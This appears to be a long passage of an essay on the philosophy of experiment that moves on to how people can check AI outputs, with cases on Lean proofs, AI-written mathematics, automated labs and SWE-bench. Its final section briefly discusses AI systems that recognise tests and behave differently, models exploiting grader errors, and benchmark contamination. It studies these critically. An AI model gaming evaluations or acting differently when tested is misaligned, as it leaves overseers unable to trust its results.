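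This is a good reason to distrust the early readings, but it doesn't show that the later ones were right. If Morpurgo kept adjusting until he got whole numbers, he might have adjusted away a real third, much as Einstein and de Haas stopped looking for errors when they reached 1. It therefore matters what moving the plates did. A simple model shows one possibility. In an electric field E that varies with position x, the force on a piece of matter with charge q and electric dipole moment p is

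F = qE + p(dE/dx).

An experimenter who divides the force by the field gets an apparent charge of

F/E = q + (p/E)(dE/dx).

The last term can have any size and differ from piece to piece, which would produce a continuous range of values. It comes from unevenness in the field, and the unevenness caused by the plates' surfaces weakens with distance from the plates. Moving the plates apart should therefore shrink this term and leave q unchanged. In an invented example, two pieces at first appear to have 0.20 and 0.45 of a unit more than a whole number. If these figures settle at 0 and 0.33 as the plates move apart, the experimenter has found a third of a unit. On this model the adjustment favors neither theory, even if Morpurgo tried it because he wanted an acceptable value.

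Ackermann accepted much of Pickering's picture but argued that the apparatus is less adjustable than either theory. Experimenters can often see at once that a change to the apparatus is an improvement, but a better theory of the apparatus counts for little until somebody makes the change it recommends and the change works. Ackermann suggests that this small asymmetry might ultimately explain why science is objective. Morpurgo could adjust his apparatus easily, by moving two plates, but he couldn't choose what readings he would get afterward, which seems to be the important part of Ackermann's point.

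Pickering came closer to this view in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995). He described research as a cycle of "resistance" and "accommodation", in which the apparatus doesn't do what the scientist wants and she changes the apparatus, her theories or her goals. He accepted that the outcome depends on how the world is. But he made little use of this when he discussed William Fairbank, whose group claimed in the late 1970s and early 1980s to have found fractional charges in the niobium-ball experiment that Hacking admired. Pickering wrote that events had simply "worked out differently in the two instances", and that nobody needed to say more about why Fairbank and Morpurgo disagreed.

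The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Morpurgo and Fairbank could not both be right about whether fractional charges exist. Pickering might reply that he was explaining why each man believed his own result. But Fairbank's apparatus and theories supported one another just as well as Morpurgo's did, and other physicists did not confirm Fairbank's result. Mutual support within one laboratory is therefore not enough to explain why a result lasts.

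### Two histories of the weak neutral current

Pickering and Galison both studied the discovery of weak neutral currents, so their explanations of the same episode can be compared. The sign of a weak neutral current is a collision in which an unseen neutrino produces debris but no muon.

In the 1960s almost all physicists thought that such collisions never happened. They had looked for neutral currents in the decays of particles called kaons and found fewer than one in a million in some cases. According to the physics magazine CERN Courier, a team with a small bubble chamber at CERN published a limit for neutrino collisions in 1964. It was about 3 percent of the corresponding ordinary events, though members of the team later replaced it with a weaker limit. The unified theory of Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam, from 1967 and 1968, required neutral currents, but experimenters became interested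 in it only after Gerard 't Hooft proved in 1971 that physicists could use it to calculate results to any desired accuracy.

Pickering explained what followed mainly by this interest. In *Against Putting the Phenomena First* (1984) he argued that particle physicists accepted the neutral current because they could "ply their trade more profitably" if it was real. The neutral current gave theorists a theory to develop and experimenters new quantities to measure. He had written earlier that scientific communities tend to reject data that conflict with their commitments and to tune their techniques to phenomena that fit those commitments.

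Much of the history in Galison's *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* is consistent with this. Physicists designed both decisive experiments for other purposes, mainly to look for the W boson. In 1971, physicists using Gargamelle, a large new bubble chamber at CERN, noticed energetic events without muons but thought them merely curious. At Fermilab, the Harvard group and its partners changed their muon trigger after Weinberg telephoned Carlo Rubbia, one of the leaders. Rubbia later said he had favored the change because Weinberg gave him a good reason for it. Galison even says that by April 1973 the Gargamelle physicists were trying to justify a number that agreed with the Weinberg–Salam theory. They decided to publish in July partly because they heard the Fermilab group was close behind.

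The Gargamelle physicists spent most of their effort on neutrons. In March 1973 they had 130 events without a muon and 551 with one, a ratio of 0.24. The neutrino beam also knocked neutrons out of the magnets and the floor around the chamber. A neutron leaves no track, so if one entered the chamber and hit a nucleus, the photograph looked like a neutral-current event. The physicists discarded events whose visible debris had less than 1 GeV of energy, since neutrons tended to produce low-energy events. To estimate how many false events remained, they used "associated events", in which they could see where the neutron came from. In these, a neutrino collision inside the chamber produced a muon and a neutron, and the neutron hit something farther along.

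One member of the group, André Rousset, found a simple way to do this, and many of his colleagues found it especially convincing. Suppose that neutrinos produce neutrons at the same rate in the chamber and in the material around it. Then as many neutrons enter the chamber as leave it. If a neutron produced inside has an average probability p of hitting something before it gets out, a fraction p of these neutrons give associated events and 1 − p escape. An equal number from outside replace the ones that escape and cause false neutral-current events. So

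false events / associated events = (1 − p)/p.

For a neutron that starts a distance L from the end of the chamber,

p = 1 − e^(−L/λ),

where λ is the average distance a neutron travels before it hits something. If L equals λ, for example, p is 0.63, and there should be about 58 false events for every 100 associated ones. The group also allowed for the shape of the beam, the dense material around the chamber, and neutrons that knock out further neutrons. Neutrons could still explain no more than about 20 percent of the excess.

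This argument doesn't assume that neutral currents exist, so it is independent of the theory being tested. But Schindler argues that the theory was critical to physicists' judgment of whether their data were reliable. Galison's remark about April 1973 gives this some support, since people who hope for a particular number may stop looking for other sources of error once they get it. The group does not seem to have stopped early, however. One member recalled that André Lagarrigue, who led the project, came to his office almost every day with another possible background.

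Some members relied more on a single photograph than on the neutron estimates. The photograph, found at Aachen in January 1973, showed an electron that a neutrino seemed to have knocked forward. The woman who first scanned it had mistaken the electron for a muon.

The Fermilab experiment is a harder case for Pickering, because two of its leaders, David Cline and Alfred Mann, had previously set very low limits on neutral currents in kaon decays. Cline expected to set another. Their first detector gave a ratio of neutral-current events to ordinary ones of 0.42 ± 0.08, and later, with more data, 0.29 ± 0.09. Mann recalled that the group first concluded that it was making some mistake and missing muons. To catch more of them, the physicists moved a spark chamber closer to the target, which left only 13 inches of steel in front of it to stop other particles, instead of four feet of iron.

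With the new arrangement the effect almost disappeared. In November 1973 the group drafted a paper that gave a ratio of 0.05 ± 0.05 and said that this seemed to disagree with both CERN and Weinberg's theory. Cline, Mann and Rubbia signed a letter to Lagarrigue with similar news. Fermilab's director advised them to wait, so they never sent it, but Rubbia took an unsigned copy to CERN. CERN's director general, who feared a public embarrassment, called in the Gargamelle group and questioned its members about their experiment, but they stood by their result.

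The steel turned out to be too thin to stop all the hadrons (strongly interacting particles, such as pions), and the group counted those that passed through as muons. The physicists had estimated that this happened in 13 percent of cases, less than half the true figure. As they corrected the estimate, the events without muons returned. In December Cline wrote that he did not see how to make the effects "go away".

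The two histories differ largely in emphasis. Both make clear that theory led physicists to search for neutral currents. Galison asks how the experimenters convinced themselves, while Pickering is more concerned with why the profession as a whole accepted the result. A theorist who never looked at a neutron estimate may well have accepted it because of the work it made possible. Woodward (1989) lists weak neutral currents among the stable features of the world that theories try to explain. He thinks philosophers can learn from sociologists' findings about experimental skill without accepting the relativist conclusions that often accompany them.

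The two histories conflict about what changed the experimenters' minds. Experimenters could expect as much future work from the theory in November 1973 as in December. If that prospect had decided the matter, Cline and Mann would have had no reason to draft a paper against neutral currents and then abandon it. Their estimate of how many hadrons got through the steel did change in those weeks. Pickering could say that CERN's announcement had given them more to gain from accepting neutral currents, but CERN made the announcement in July, before they wrote the draft.

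They also suggest different reasons why physicists in the 1960s did not find the effect. Physicists' commitments might explain why they attributed such events to neutrons, and Helmut Faissner, who worked on the early CERN experiments, later put part of the blame on "theoretical prejudice". Galison adds that the older chambers were shorter than the distance a neutron typically travels in the liquid, so nobody could see neutron collisions becoming rarer away from the walls. This would have limited physicists who believed in neutral currents as much as those who did not.

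### Ideas, things and marks

Hacking developed his own version of mutual adjustment in "The Self-Vindication of the Laboratory Sciences" (1992), which appeared in *Science as Practice and Culture*, a collection that Pickering edited. He lists fifteen elements of an experiment in three groups, which the Gargamelle experiment can illustrate:

- Ideas are the questions, background knowledge, general theory, topical hypotheses and model of the apparatus. The calculation of how far neutrons travel belongs to the model of the apparatus.
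- Things are the target, whatever modifies it, the detectors, the tools and the devices that generate data. The target was the nuclei in the liquid, the neutrino beam acted on them, and cameras generated the data.
- Marks are the data and what people do with them, which is to assess, reduce, analyze and interpret them. The physicists began with photographs and reduced them to counts such as 130 and 551.

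Scientists can alter any of these. As a laboratory science matures, they bring all of them into agreement, and Hacking calls the result self-vindicating. The theories are true to the phenomena the instruments produce, and scientists developed the instruments and theories together. When a new instrument gives data that an old theory can't account for, scientists can develop another theory for the new data and keep the old one for the data it fits. Physicists still treat light as rays when they design a magnifying glass, although Abbe needed waves to explain the microscope. If a laboratory science also works outside the laboratory, Hacking writes, "it is not the truth of anything" that explains why.

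Adjustment doesn't guarantee agreement, however. That depends on how much scientists can adjust and how many results they have to fit. Suppose a physicist converts a position x on a spectrometer's scale into a wavelength with the formula

λ = a + bx.

She can always choose a and b to fit two of the four visible hydrogen lines, which leaves the other two to test the instrument. If she adds a term cx², she can fit three lines, and only one is left as a test. Hacking's fifteen elements give scientists far more freedom than this, but a mature science also has far more results to fit. Agreement that could easily have failed is evidence in Mayo's sense, even if people worked hard to reach it.

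Readers have wondered whether Hacking's 1992 paper withdraws what he said in 1983. In *Were experiments ever neglected?*, Simons and Vagelli explain that, in Hacking's earlier view, laboratory phenomena depend on people's ability to reproduce them but can be largely independent of general theories. His later remark that data may count as a phenomenon only when theory can interpret them seems to conflict with this. In 1992 he also denied that scientists check theories against "a passive world".

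Iseda argues in *Did Hacking Convert?* that Hacking did not give up his realism about entities. His new list of fifteen elements still includes entities, now called targets. He still held that experimenters create phenomena, such as the photoelectric effect in a pure form, but not electrons. Hacking himself said that his thesis had almost nothing to do with the realism debate. Iseda admits that entities have lost their special position, since targets are only one of the fifteen elements and some experiments have no target.

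It is harder to say whether Hacking stopped believing that experimental results are independent of theory. If the "theory" that interprets the data can be a theory of the apparatus or a topical hypothesis, he hardly changed his mind, because in 1983 he had already accepted that experimenters need ideas about their equipment. If he meant a general theory of the phenomenon, his claim is false for the silver beam, which physicists accepted as a real effect before they could explain it. The more charitable reading is probably that he had moved from explaining why a single effect lasts to explaining why a whole laboratory science does.

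### The overthrow of parity conservation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether scientists can always adjust theory and apparatus to each other. A good test is a well-supported experimental result that contradicts an established theory. The principle of parity conservation implies that the mirror image of any physical process is also possible and happens at the same rate. According to CERN Courier, physicists had relied on this principle for a quarter of a century when Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang questioned it in 1956. They were trying to explain why two particles that otherwise seemed identical decayed into states of opposite parity. They pointed out that nobody had tested the principle for the weak interaction, which causes such decays.

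Chien-Shiung Wu and her collaborators tested it with radioactive cobalt. They cooled the cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could line up the spins of its nuclei, and counted the electrons that came out. The number that leaves at an angle θ to the spin is proportional to

1 + a cos θ.

A mirror at right angles to the spin axis leaves the direction of rotation unchanged but reverses the electron's motion along the axis. This turns θ into 180° − θ and changes the sign of cos θ. If the mirror-image process happens at the same rate, 1 + a cos θ must equal 1 − a cos θ at every angle, so a must be zero.

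More electrons left the cobalt nuclei against the direction of their spin than along it. Reversing the magnetic field reversed the difference. As the cobalt warmed up and its nuclei lost their alignment, the difference disappeared within minutes, although the field was still on, so it could not have come merely from the field bending the electrons' paths. Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich found a similar effect in muon decays, using quite different equipment.

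Wolfgang Pauli, a leading theorist of the time, had said he was ready to bet a large sum that the experiments would show no difference between left and right. But physicists accepted the results almost immediately and gave up the principle of left-right symmetry for weak interactions. If they generally rejected data that conflicted with their commitments, they should have rejected these results.

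Pickering's broader account can accommodate this, because it allows scientists to restore agreement by changing the theory. But we can't predict which part they will change from that account, or from the reasons he gives for why scientists accept a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that overthrowing a theory sometimes creates more work than keeping it. In the parity case, existing commitments favored rejecting the data and the prospect of future work favored accepting them, so a historian could have explained either outcome afterward. The controls that Wu's group used explain the outcome better, because they left physicists with no plausible change to the theory of the apparatus that would have saved parity.

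The neglect of Cox's experiment supports Pickering to some extent, but only in showing how theory can keep a result from getting attention. Wu's experiment shows what happened once physicists paid attention.

In a related case, physicists tried much harder to save the theory. In 1964 James Christenson and his colleagues found that a long-lived neutral kaon sometimes decays into two pions. This seemed to violate CP symmetry, under which physics stays the same if one exchanges left with right and particles with antiparticles. Physicists proposed at least ten other explanations, including an unseen particle and a "shadow" universe that interacts with ours only through the weak force. By the end of 1967 they had tested and rejected all ten. Although they had been willing to adjust almost anything, they could not make the result agree with the symmetry.

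### Hacking's three points of dispute

In 1999 Hacking tried to state what still divides "constructionists", such as Pickering and Latour, from their critics. He identified three "sticking points" on which he thought reasonable people might disagree forever.

Pickering believes that the development of physics is contingent. The physics of the 1970s could have developed without quarks and been just as successful by its own standards, without being equivalent to the physics we have. He claims that nothing determines in advance what researchers will build, how it will fail, and how they will respond. Hacking distinguishes this from the logical point that many theories are consistent with the same data. Many physicists find Pickering's view absurd. Sheldon Glashow wrote that intelligent aliens would arrive at the same system as ours, and Weinberg wrote that we would find the same laws if we translated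 their scientific works. Hacking doubts that this settles much, because we might recognize alien writing as physics only if we could translate it into our own. It is also unclear what makes two theories equivalent. Richard Feynman observed that three formulations of the law of gravity have exactly the same consequences but are very different for a physicist trying to guess new laws.

Pickering and Franklin argued about contingency in the case of parity violation in atoms. In the late 1970s groups at Oxford and the University of Washington looked for the small violation that the Weinberg–Salam theory predicted and did not find it. In 1978 an experiment at Stanford found the parity violation that the theory predicted in electron scattering. According to *Do Mutants Have to be Slain* (1990), Pickering regarded the Oxford and Washington experiments as "mutants" that had been slain. He thought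 that theorists could have devised a variant of the theory to fit both sets of results. Franklin replied that they had little reason to try. The Stanford data fitted one class of variants with a probability of only 0.0006, and groups at Berkeley and Novosibirsk had meanwhile found the effect in atoms. Pickering is probably right that another theory was possible, but it doesn't follow that pursuing one would have been equally reasonable.

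Contingency is easier to accept for the questions scientists ask than for the answers they get. Physicists might never have thought of cooling radioactive cobalt in a magnetic field, but once they ran the experiment, they could not choose how many electrons would come out on each side.

Hacking's next point, nominalism, concerns whether the world has a structure of its own that good scientific names capture, or the structure belongs only to our descriptions. Weinberg complained about the title of Pickering's book *Constructing Quarks*, saying that no mountaineer would call a book *Constructing Everest*. Latour and Steve Woolgar, who studied a biology laboratory, wrote that "out-there-ness" is a consequence of scientific work and not its cause. Hacking defends a modest version of this, arguing that someone who has listed all the evidence for the big bang gives no further reason to believe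 in it by adding that it is true. Experiments can do little to settle the larger dispute, because a nominalist can accept every reading, and expect the next sample of cobalt to behave like the last, without believing that the word "cobalt" marks a division in nature.

Constructionists and their opponents also disagree about why scientific beliefs are stable. Constructionists think the explanation must include something outside the content of the science, such as social interests or networks, while their opponents think the evidence and arguments are enough. Hacking doubts that anyone will ever resolve this, because the opponents can always find good reasons for a belief afterward, and constructionists can always find a moment when those reasons compelled no one.

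This may be true of the history of physics as a whole, but historians can sometimes do better with a single decision. News of a rival group helps explain why the Gargamelle group published in July 1973 and not later, but it doesn't explain why they kept their result when that rival group reported that the effect had vanished. Paul Musset, who had announced the discovery, then advised his colleagues to say less about Weinberg's theory and do more work on the neutrons.

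## Checking AI outputs without following the AI's reasoning

The Gargamelle physicists could explain how they had estimated the number of false events, and anyone who doubted a step could recalculate it. An overseer, the person or institution deciding whether to accept an AI system's output or trust the system, often can't check the AI's reasoning this way. The output may be a proof too long to read, or a prediction from a neural network that nobody understands in detail. The AI can usually explain its answer, but whatever led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to defend that answer convincingly. The overseer therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the AI's explanation, much as an experimenter needs a result that doesn't assume the theory being tested.

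The philosopher Eamon Duede thinks scientists often have such checks. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), he distinguishes how scientists find an idea from how they justify it. If mathematicians use a neural network to find a pattern and then prove a theorem about it, nobody has to understand the network to accept the theorem. His argument is convincing when people supply the justification themselves, but it leaves open what they should do when the AI also writes the proof or interprets the experiment.

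In an earlier paper, *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), Duede argued that AI systems have features of both scientific instruments and human experts, but that the usual reasons for trusting either do not apply to AI. Hacking's account of microscopes casts some doubt on the claim about instruments, because biologists long trusted microscopes while holding the wrong theory of how they worked. Perhaps people could come to trust an AI in the same way, by using it and calibrating it on questions whose answers they know. But calibration helps only if new cases resemble the old ones. A lens bends light from an alga and from a blood cell by the same laws, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to expect that an AI that has proved a hundred known theorems will be right about an unknown one. Checking an AI's output therefore usually gives an overseer better grounds for accepting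 it than the system's track record does.

### What Lean checks

In mathematics, the strongest check of this kind comes from a proof assistant, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. In Lean, the one OpenAI uses, a person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems by fixed rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from an AI or a person, and it doesn't use any explanation that comes with the proof. The overseer does have to confirm that the author has not added axioms or used the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unproved step, but Lean can list both.

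The overseer still relies on a theory of the apparatus, namely that the kernel applies its rules correctly. But the kernel is short enough for people to examine, and they have tried it on a large library of known mathematics. Its rules also do not assume the theorem being checked. Duede's argument concerns deep learning, not proof assistants, but in his terms a proof assistant seems much more like an instrument than an AI does.

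A Lean check also avoids the problem James Levine demonstrated when he selected thresholds for random numbers. An AI can try a million proofs and submit the one Lean accepts without creating this problem, because Lean's kernel doesn't accept some fraction of bad proofs by chance.

But Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author claims. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example in which a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and then sets r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation, so r does not exist either. But Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If a translation uses this function, n is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts a valid proof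 that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, even though the textbook never defined r successfully.

A correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that the original argument was correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 this product is −1, while the expression equals 1.) They asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took this as a check on the original proof would have accepted a false proof.

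They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether solutions of the equations of fluid flow can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the problem, and released a paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a quantity using m + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from, but the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5.

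The difference comes from how each proof adds up contributions from a two-dimensional grid of frequencies k. Such a sum is finite if its terms shrink faster than 1/|k|². The m derivatives multiply each term by |k|ᵐ, and another step in the calculation multiplies it by |k|. If the bound uses m + 4 derivatives of the original function, the terms shrink like

|k|ᵐ × |k| / |k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/|k|³,

and with m + 5 they shrink like 1/|k|⁴. Both sums are finite, but a bound that needs the extra derivative is weaker. In another step, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method.

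Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters a good deal to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemmas, because Lean has not checked them. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can largely ignore it, as long as the formal statement is the right one.

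Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case, because whether a definition refers to anything can depend on questions that no algorithm can answer in general. But a translator can stop until someone proves that the defined object exists.

The greater practical difficulty is the number of statements to check. An overseer can accept a theorem without reading its proof, but still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean had checked the proofs, but Meta relied mainly on other AIs to check whether the translations were faithful to the textbooks. One Lean user examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56 percent of the target statements and could not find any that were formalized accurately.

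### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published "Sharing AI progress in mathematics" on October 6, 2026, releasing 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean versions.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long proof, but Lean would normally reject the proof because a later step would not follow.

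Mathematicians therefore had much better reason to believe some of the manuscripts than others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects errors, some of them possibly serious, and is mainly worried about the proofs without Lean versions. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes Alex Townsend of Cornell, who thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

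Checking a proof in Lean also provides no evidence for OpenAI's claim that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises people to treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. The same article says that an advisory group of mathematicians set up by OpenAI confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them.

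People also have to judge whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed. Even if all of those solutions had been verified in Lean, that would not have shown that any of them were new.

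A proof can be valid even if nobody understands it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found the manuscript on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. If the manuscript had a faithful Lean version, he could know that the theorem is true without learning why.

On October 26, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until OpenAI releases the proof, people outside the committee can't check it by any method.

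### Laboratory tests

An AI's claim about materials or cells has to be tested by experiment, and people can often run the experiment without knowing how the AI arrived at the claim. But someone has to interpret the measurements, and if an AI does that too, the check may not be independent of the AI's account.

This happened with the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in Nature that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Robots mixed and heated powders and recorded how the products scattered X-rays. Software then compared the X-ray patterns with those expected for the target compounds and classified each attempt as a success or a failure.

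Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalyzed the patterns and argued in 2024 that the A-Lab had not made any new compounds. They thought about two-thirds of its successes were probably known materials in which different metal atoms occupy the same positions at random. The software had identified them as new materials in which each metal has its own positions.

X-rays can tell these apart, but not equally well in every case. In a simplified crystal in which metals A and B alternate, the regular order produces extra peaks. Their strength relative to the main peaks is roughly

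((Z_A − Z_B) / (Z_A + Z_B))²,

where Z is the number of electrons in an atom. For magnesium (12 electrons) and nickel (28), this is 16 percent, so if the extra peaks are missing, the metals are probably not in order. For manganese (25) and nickel, it is only about 0.3 percent, and noise could hide the peaks even if the order were perfect. In Mayo's terms, the X-ray pattern is a severe test of order for magnesium and nickel but a very weak one for manganese and nickel. An overseer who only learns that a pattern "matches" a target compound doesn't know which of these situations she is in.

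Ceder accepted that a person could analyze the patterns better than the software had, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The dispute also shows why an experiment is worth more than an AI's prediction. The X-ray patterns did not depend on the software's interpretation, so the critics could reanalyze them and reach a different conclusion.

Experimenters have a better check when they carry out and interpret the test themselves. In 2025 Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford tested suggestions for treating liver scarring that came from Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses. The system suggested three kinds of drug target, and Peltz chose two others. His group tried drugs aimed at these targets on small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. Drugs aimed at two of the AI's three targets reduced the scarring, while those aimed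 at Peltz's targets did not.

Google employees co-wrote the paper, so the test was not fully independent of the AI's developer. But the tissue's response did not depend on why anyone had suggested a drug. Human interpretation mainly came in when researchers treated the tissue as a surrogate for a patient's liver, which it only partly resembles. The result is good evidence that the drugs affect this tissue, but much weaker evidence that they would help patients.

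José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out through experiments, but not published, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The DNA builds its own protein shell and picks up tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. When the researchers asked the AI co-scientist how the DNA spreads, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer. Because the experiments came first, nobody could have adjusted them to fit the AI's hypothesis. The system had access to an earlier paper by the group that contained part of the answer, which makes the AI's performance less impressive but doesn't weaken the evidence for the hypothesis.

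### Running code against tests

A programmer can check an AI's code by running it, without reading it. SWE-bench is a widely used set of programming problems taken from real open-source projects. The AI gets a project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix. Evaluators then run tests that the project's developers wrote. If the code passes, it gave the required results in the cases tested, however the AI explained it.

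Tests provide weaker assurance than a Lean proof because they cover only some cases. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible inputs. A proof can cover all of them, while a typical set of tests covers a handful. The tests can also specify the wrong behavior.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had already screened for quality. The auditors examined 138 problems that AI models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests required a function name that the problem description did not mention. The flawed problems come to about 82, or 16 percent of the whole set. The share could be higher because the other problems were not audited, but the 59.4 percent rate should not be applied to them, because the auditors had chosen problems that models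 found hard. Later in the year OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, were broken.

The developers had written many of these tests to check their own repair, and evaluators then used them to judge everyone else's. The muon trigger at Fermilab had a similar fault, since it suited only the events its designers had in mind. To notice this fault in the tests, someone has to compare each one with the description, and running the code was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

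A flawed test can also make an AI look better than it is. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses the unmentioned function name with probability 0.9 if it has seen the developers' solution and 0.01 if it hasn't. Passing the test then favors, by 90 to 1, the hypothesis that the model has seen the solution. The code may still be good, and someone who only wants the fault repaired can use it, but passing is poor evidence that the model can solve new problems.

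### Research that experts have to judge

Much scientific work has no test to run or formal statement to prove. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave it to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

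The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help and had supplied code to reproduce their results. An overseer who only ran the code would have found little wrong, but the reviewers objected to the choice of data and to the conclusions. One agent had looked for signs inside a model that its input data had changed in character. It tried a few signals, none of which worked, and concluded that there were none to find, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Maxwell made much the same mistake when he saw no tilt in his spinning coil. Rerunning the code can confirm that the agent's experiments found nothing, but only someone who knows the subject can see that they had little chance of finding anything.

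Expert judgment is not very reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues cite trials in which two NeurIPS conference committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The reviewers in the new study had spent months on the same questions, so they knew far more than ordinary reviewers. But they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach, a problem that resembles Collins's experimenters' regress.

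That bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because AI reviewers that had not seen the original papers raised many of the same objections. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only two papers, and that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

The agents' own reviewing program recommended rejection in every round, and the human experts agreed. This agreement is little evidence that an AI could do the judging, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would have done just as well. To find out whether the program can recognize good research, someone would have to calibrate it on papers whose quality experts have already established.

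## Testing AI systems that can respond to the test

Even a calibrated reviewing program might become unreliable if a developer trained an AI to get good grades from it, because the AI might learn to exploit the program's mistakes. Overseers have the same problem when they test an AI system itself rather than one of its outputs. Developers may train the system to do well on the test, or the system may recognize the test and behave differently during it.

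Physicists also disturb the things they measure. In quantum mechanics, measuring a silver atom's spin in one direction generally changes what a later measurement in another direction will show. But the disturbance depends only on the magnet and the atom, and would be the same if nobody were doing an experiment.

### Indifferent and interactive kinds

In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking calls "quark" an indifferent kind, because calling something a quark makes no difference to it. Physicists can affect quarks in an accelerator, but not by letting them know what physicists think. People can learn how others classify them and may change as a result, so Hacking calls many classifications of people interactive kinds. Some schools, for example, once put children they classed as hyperactive in rooms with curtained windows and bare walls, with a teacher in a plain black dress. The children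 responded not only to the word but to everything the school did because of it. When people change in this way, what others knew about them may become false, and the classification has to change too. Hacking calls this a looping effect. He thinks it makes the targets of the social sciences move, while those of the natural sciences stay still.

Hacking's account requires awareness, so he counts microbes as indifferent. They evolve resistance to drugs but don't know what people are doing to them. He mentioned intelligent machines only briefly in 1999 and left the question for later. In *Making Up a Mimic*, Fellows (2023) argues that AI tools are indifferent kinds that programmers have designed to seem interactive. She saw no evidence that they change their behavior because of how people classify them. Most research on whether AI models recognize tests is more recent than her paper.

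Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, denies that looping requires awareness. Hacking had said that the vaccine, "not our words", kills tuberculosis bacteria. Khalidi replies that words alone rarely change people either, since somebody has to act on the classification. In his main example, the dog, people picked out the tamer wolves, bred and trained their descendants, and eventually had a new kind of animal that needed new names.

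AI systems fit Khalidi's account because developers train them to meet descriptions such as "helpful" or "safe" and then revise the descriptions. There is also some evidence that the descriptions themselves affect the systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models on text with varying amounts of discussion about AI. Adding documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models behave worse, and adding documents about well-behaved ones cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. These models are closer to Hacking's human cases than the microbes are, since text about AI changed the AI. The study does not show that the models were aware of being the kind of thing the documents described.

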